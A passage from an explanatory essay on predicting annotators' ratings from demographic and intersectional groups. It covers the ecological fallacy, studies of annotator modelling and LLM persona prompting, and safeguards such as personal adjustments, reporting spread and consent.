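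The *DeGraffenreid* case shows how a model could predict an outcome without identifying its cause. In January 1974, General Motors laid off every Black woman at its St. Louis plant except one, so being a Black woman there predicted a layoff almost perfectly. The layoffs resulted from the company's hiring record and its seniority rule. A model trained on the plant's records could have accurately predicted who would be laid off without any information about either, and a reader of its output might have looked for the cause in the women themselves.

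### What a 5% difference says about one person

Suppose that cells account for 5% of the variance in people's ratings and differences between people in the same cell account for the other 95%. If ratings within a cell vary by 0.9 points, as in earlier examples, the cells' averages vary by about 0.2 points. Predicting each person's cell average instead of the overall average reduces the typical error from 0.92 to 0.90 points, or by 2.5%.

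We can also ask how often the cell average misleads. If both cell averages and individual ratings follow bell curves, and cells account for a share ρ of the variance, the proportion of people who fall on the opposite side of the overall average from their cell is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{\pi}$$

| Variance between cells | Reduction in typical error | People on the opposite side from their cell | People closer to the overall average than to their cell's |
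|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 47% | 48% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 43% | 46% |
| 25% | 13% | 33% | 41% |

If differences between cells account for 5% of the variance in toxicity ratings, a developer who learns that a cell rates comments as more toxic than average, and assumes the same of one member, will be wrong 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. Even at 25%, about the share for fat mass index in the British health data, this kind of assumption is wrong for a third of people.

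The same 5% can matter a great deal for groups. The average of 100 people from one cell has a standard error of 0.09 points, so a difference of 0.2 is fairly easy to detect. A company that wants to know whether a moderation rule suits Black women as a group can use that difference, even though it can infer little from it about any one Black woman who reads a comment.

Ignoring this difference between group and person is the ecological fallacy in the loose sense used earlier. In the strict sense, the fallacy is inferring a relationship among individuals from group averages. W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 that American states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, although foreign-born people were more often illiterate. Immigrants had settled in states where more of the other residents could read, so state averages alone would have given the wrong direction for the relationship.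 Rating datasets record each person's attributes and answers together, which avoids the strict fallacy but not the loose one.

### Do demographics predict new people?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested the second claim on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. They started from a model with a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups while keeping group sizes the same.

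The demographic layers brought no significant gain. For women, the F1 score was 62.23 out of 100 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. But the model already had about 22 labels from each annotator, so group information could help only if it added something beyond those labels. Each group was also defined by a single attribute, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledged that combinations might work better.

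Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both limits in their follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment, and described each of the 2,614 annotators by age, gender, race and education together. Different versions of the model received these attributes, an ID number for the annotator, both, or neither.

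When the test annotators also appeared in the training data, attributes helped a little and ID numbers helped much more. Adding attributes to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

In the first test, the largest gains were for annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else in the test data shared, while common combinations showed no consistent gain. If only one annotator is an Asian man in his sixties with a college degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his individual habits from it. This matters especially for intersectional models, because most rare combinations in rating datasets have only one member. Better predictions for a rare identity may therefore reflect one person's habits rather than anything shared by people with that identity.

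Groups may still differ despite the null result for new annotators. The score depends on whether a model picks the right category, and a modest difference between groups often leaves the best guess unchanged. If 60% of one group and 70% of another call a comment toxic, the best guess for a member of either group is "toxic", so knowing an annotator's group would not improve the score.

Zhang and Çöltekin reached the opposite conclusion using the same source of toxicity data as the 2023 study. Their vectors for combined attributes had F1 scores about 0.1 higher than a model with a separate output for each annotator, on both hate speech and toxicity. They argue that the 2023 study found no benefit because about 20 labels per person are too few to train individual outputs.

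However, their hate speech test can't separate the effect of demographics from that of individual identity. Of the dataset's 2,316 annotators, 2,315 appear in the training data and 2,263 in the test data, so at most one test annotator was new. In the toxicity data, by the same arithmetic, about a third of the test annotators were new. That makes the toxicity result better evidence, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for the new annotators. The design also gives two people with identical attributes identical vectors, so it can't represent any disagreement between them.

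Other findings are mixed too. DEM-MoE did best on toxicity, where it had to rely on demographics for many annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts from what they had revealed about themselves. Demographic statements were the most useful kind of disclosure, but five of the person's own comments, chosen for similarity, were more useful.

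### Effects that depend on the comment

Part of the disagreement may come from looking for one effect of gender or age across every comment. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of offensive, toxic and hateful language, using regressions that included annotators' attributes, text features and interactions between them. The regressions gave each annotator a separate baseline and pulled small, uncertain effects towards zero.

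In two of the datasets, no attribute had a clear effect by itself, but age and ideology interacted strongly in one of them, a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators after filtering. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These opposite effects can cancel out when ratings are averaged over all annotators, and a model that only adds separate effects for age and ideology would miss them. This is some of the clearest evidence that attributes can interact in ratings, although it comes from one dataset and one of the two attributes, ideology, is a belief rather than a demographic category.

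Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of a third dataset, which had enough raters per comment, into two halves and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who recruited new raters with the same demographic profile would therefore have had to revise many of the conclusions.

In the fourth dataset, the clearest predictors of toxicity ratings were whether the annotator was willing to see the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. These predict the ratings better than demographics do, but asking about them is close to asking for the rating itself. They wouldn't help predict the rating of someone who hasn't yet seen the comment.

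### Finer boxes in DEM-MoE

Xu and colleagues wrote that because DEM-MoE has no explicit supervision for intersectional identities, it "may unintentionally essentialize identity". This is a reasonable concern, because if most women in the data are white, what the model learns about "woman" mostly describes white women, and it then applies this to Black women. In *Gender and Law*, Bartlett and Harris (1998) call this false universalism, the attribution of a dominant subset's characteristics to a whole group. DEM-MoE also can't distinguish two new people with the same attributes, so for any given comment, it gives them the same prediction.

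But representing intersections explicitly would fix only the first of these problems. In the invented ratings, where Black women average 3.7 and people in each cell vary by 0.9 points, adding the effects of race and gender accounts for 13% of the variance. Giving each cell its own average raises this to 17%. The other 83% is variation among people in the same cell, and even a perfect expert for Black women would predict the same rating for all of them.

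Coarse groups misrepresent their minorities, but finer groups can make the second problem worse because they leave fewer people to correct a mistaken picture. Most combinations in the doctor-patient data have only one annotator. If a model had an expert for each combination, one annotator's habits would usually become the profile of everyone else with the same eight attributes. The penalised correction described earlier reduces this risk.

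Xu and colleagues are more careful in the same paper's ethics section than in the remark, warning that DEM-MoE's outputs may reflect aggregate tendencies instead of individual preferences. They give the example of a tool that coaches doctors on communication, whose users might mistake predicted ratings for objective truth. A doctor who learned to expect one reaction from older Black women would be relying on the second claim, however many experts the model had for them.

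### When a language model speaks for a group

Persona prompting adds another risk, because the model writes in a person's voice as well as producing a number. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four language models with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender, such as Black women. Participants and models answered open questions on subjects such as life in American society, immigration and whether a message was toxic. The researchers collected about 100 answers from each source for each identity.

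They first tested for *misportrayal*, by asking people to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to. If a model's answers resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers, the model was reproducing an outsider's view. They measured similarity in six ways, using word overlap, sentence embeddings and answers converted to a five-point scale. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. For white people the figure was 23 of 24, perhaps because white people rarely mention their race when they write.

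The second test was for *flattening*, meaning too little variety within a group. The researchers measured how many unusual phrases the answers contained, how far apart their embeddings were, how widely the embeddings spread and how many of the five scale points the answers covered. Nearly every model's answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity. GPT-4's 100 answers typically covered only three of the five points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve this because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

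Wang and colleagues argue that flattening follows from training, because the usual objective rewards a model for producing likely text. This part of their case is weaker than the measurements. Suppose 70% of a group answer yes and 30% no, and the model says yes with probability *q*. The objective is to minimise

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The minimum is at *q* = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A model that answered yes 95% of the time would have a loss of 0.93. The objective therefore rewards matching the group's real variety, provided the training text shows which group the writer belongs to. Missing information about writers and later training as a chatbot are more likely causes than the objective, and developers could change both. The four models date from 2023, but newer models tend to drop one of two attributes, which suggests that the problem persists.

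The examples for Black women come from a third test, which checked whether demographic prompts are a good way to get varied answers. When told to speak as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened answers with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", while as a white man it wrote "Hey buddy". Llama-2 began most of its answers as a Black woman with "Oh, girl". These openings are stereotypes of speech. They treat the combination of race and gender as a distinct type but give no information about what Black women think, so a model can represent an intersection and still essentialise it.

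The researchers could also get varied answers without such prompts. Short invented biographies, personality types and even star signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as race or gender. Because star signs can spread the answers as much as racial groups do, the spread isn't evidence that the model knows how racial groups differ.

However, Wang and colleagues found no clear misportrayal on toxicity and similar labelling tasks, because identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. The risk is therefore probably greater for simulated interviews than for predicted ratings.

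Whether seeing group-labelled predictions makes people more essentialist is a separate question, and the most relevant evidence concerns ordinary language. In experiments that Marjorie Rhodes and colleagues published in 2012, children and adults learned about an invented people called Zarpies from a picture book. Those who heard general statements ("Zarpies are scared of ladybugs") developed stronger essentialist beliefs than those who heard the same facts about individual Zarpies. A dashboard statement such as "Black women find this toxic" has the same general form and could have the same effect, but a chart of averages differs from a picture book, and adults already have beliefs about real groups.

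### The case for keeping groups

Leaving demographics out also has a drawback. A model without them can still learn the majority's judgment and apply it to everyone, so its errors still affect the groups it no longer describes. A majority vote does this when it discards the objections of the people a remark targets.

Averages over all comments can also hide large differences between groups on a few of them. In the "lynching tree" conversation, which 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called unsafe, race explains about 12% of the variance in their answers. Guessing each rater's answer from race would be right for 67% of them, compared with 52% for the best single guess applied to everyone. Even in this conversation, one of the most striking in the dataset, guessing from race fails for a third of these raters, but a developer who ignored race would miss why the conversation is a problem.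 Orlikowski and colleagues likewise expected group layers to help more on comments that refer to the groups being modelled.

Feminist and postcolonial writers faced a similar dilemma, since a movement can't demand anything for women without speaking of women. In 1985 the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak defended what became known as *strategic essentialism*, the idea that a group may present itself as unified for a specific, openly stated political purpose while knowing that the unity is partly a fiction. Spivak later distanced herself from the phrase because people used it to excuse essentialism in general.

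The idea transfers to auditing better than to prediction. An auditor can treat Black women as one group to check whether a moderation system overrules them more often than others, then stop using the category when the check is done. This comparison needs only the first claim, that groups may differ on average. A company that uses the same groups to decide what each user may see has no set point at which to stop using them, and the users didn't choose to be treated as a group.

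### Safeguards and their limits

The most effective protection against reducing people to their group is to give each person their own term in the model, so that the group's prediction is a first guess that the person's own ratings can override. Suppose the average ratings of people in a cell have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and one person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point around their own average. After five ratings, the person's own record should get 64% of the weight and the cell's prediction 36%. After twenty, the person's record should get 88%.

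In Raj's study of rating scales, partially pooled personal adjustments beat a single adjustment for everyone once each person had given about five ratings. Unpooled adjustments needed about 20. With only three ratings per person, partial pooling made predictions worse. Personal adjustments also require the developer to store each person's judgments, and they can't help with someone who hasn't provided any.

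Reporting the spread takes less work. A reader told only that Black women average 3.7 may picture a typical member. Adding that about two thirds of them give ratings between 2.8 and 4.6 shows how much they disagree. Models can learn to predict the spread directly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built a dataset of 3,362 survey questions for training language models to predict how a group's answers are distributed. A distribution can still be wrong, and a small cell gives little evidence about its shape, so the number of people in the cell should be reported with it.

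Letting people describe themselves avoids forcing them into a form's categories, but the benefit can disappear during analysis. Maurer and colleagues merged some combinations of race to keep the number of categories manageable and removed annotators who had given more than one sexuality or religion. Such steps are common and make the statistics possible, but they remove some of the people an intersectional analysis is meant to study. Free-text descriptions keep more detail but leave even fewer people in each cell.

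The wording of a persona prompt matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviewed prompts from 47 papers and found that they differ in how they assign the role and signal demographics. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black woman" with names common among Black women, the answers were often closer to what Black women had written. This reduced misportrayal but didn't eliminate it, and names can't signal attributes such as impaired vision.

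A developer could also replace demographics with values or past behaviour. In the dataset that Maurer and colleagues split in half, concern for protecting others from harm was the only personal characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves. Values are closer than age or race to the reasons for a judgment, and people can change them. But "high-care people" can become a fixed type as easily as "women" can, and a company that stops collecting demographics can no longer check whether its system fails Black women. The evidence favours predicting from values and behaviour, and keeping voluntary demographic data for evaluation.

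Consent is harder to arrange than any of these. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021) proposes that researchers ask, before building a system, why they should automate the task, how it will affect different groups and how others could abuse it. Demographic prediction affects at least two sets of people. Raters can agree to share their own judgments and attributes, but one Black woman can't consent on behalf of the others whom her ratings will help to describe. The people whose reactions the system predicts may never have taken part. A developer can at least show them which attributes the system uses, let them correct or delete those attributes, and let their own answer replace the prediction.
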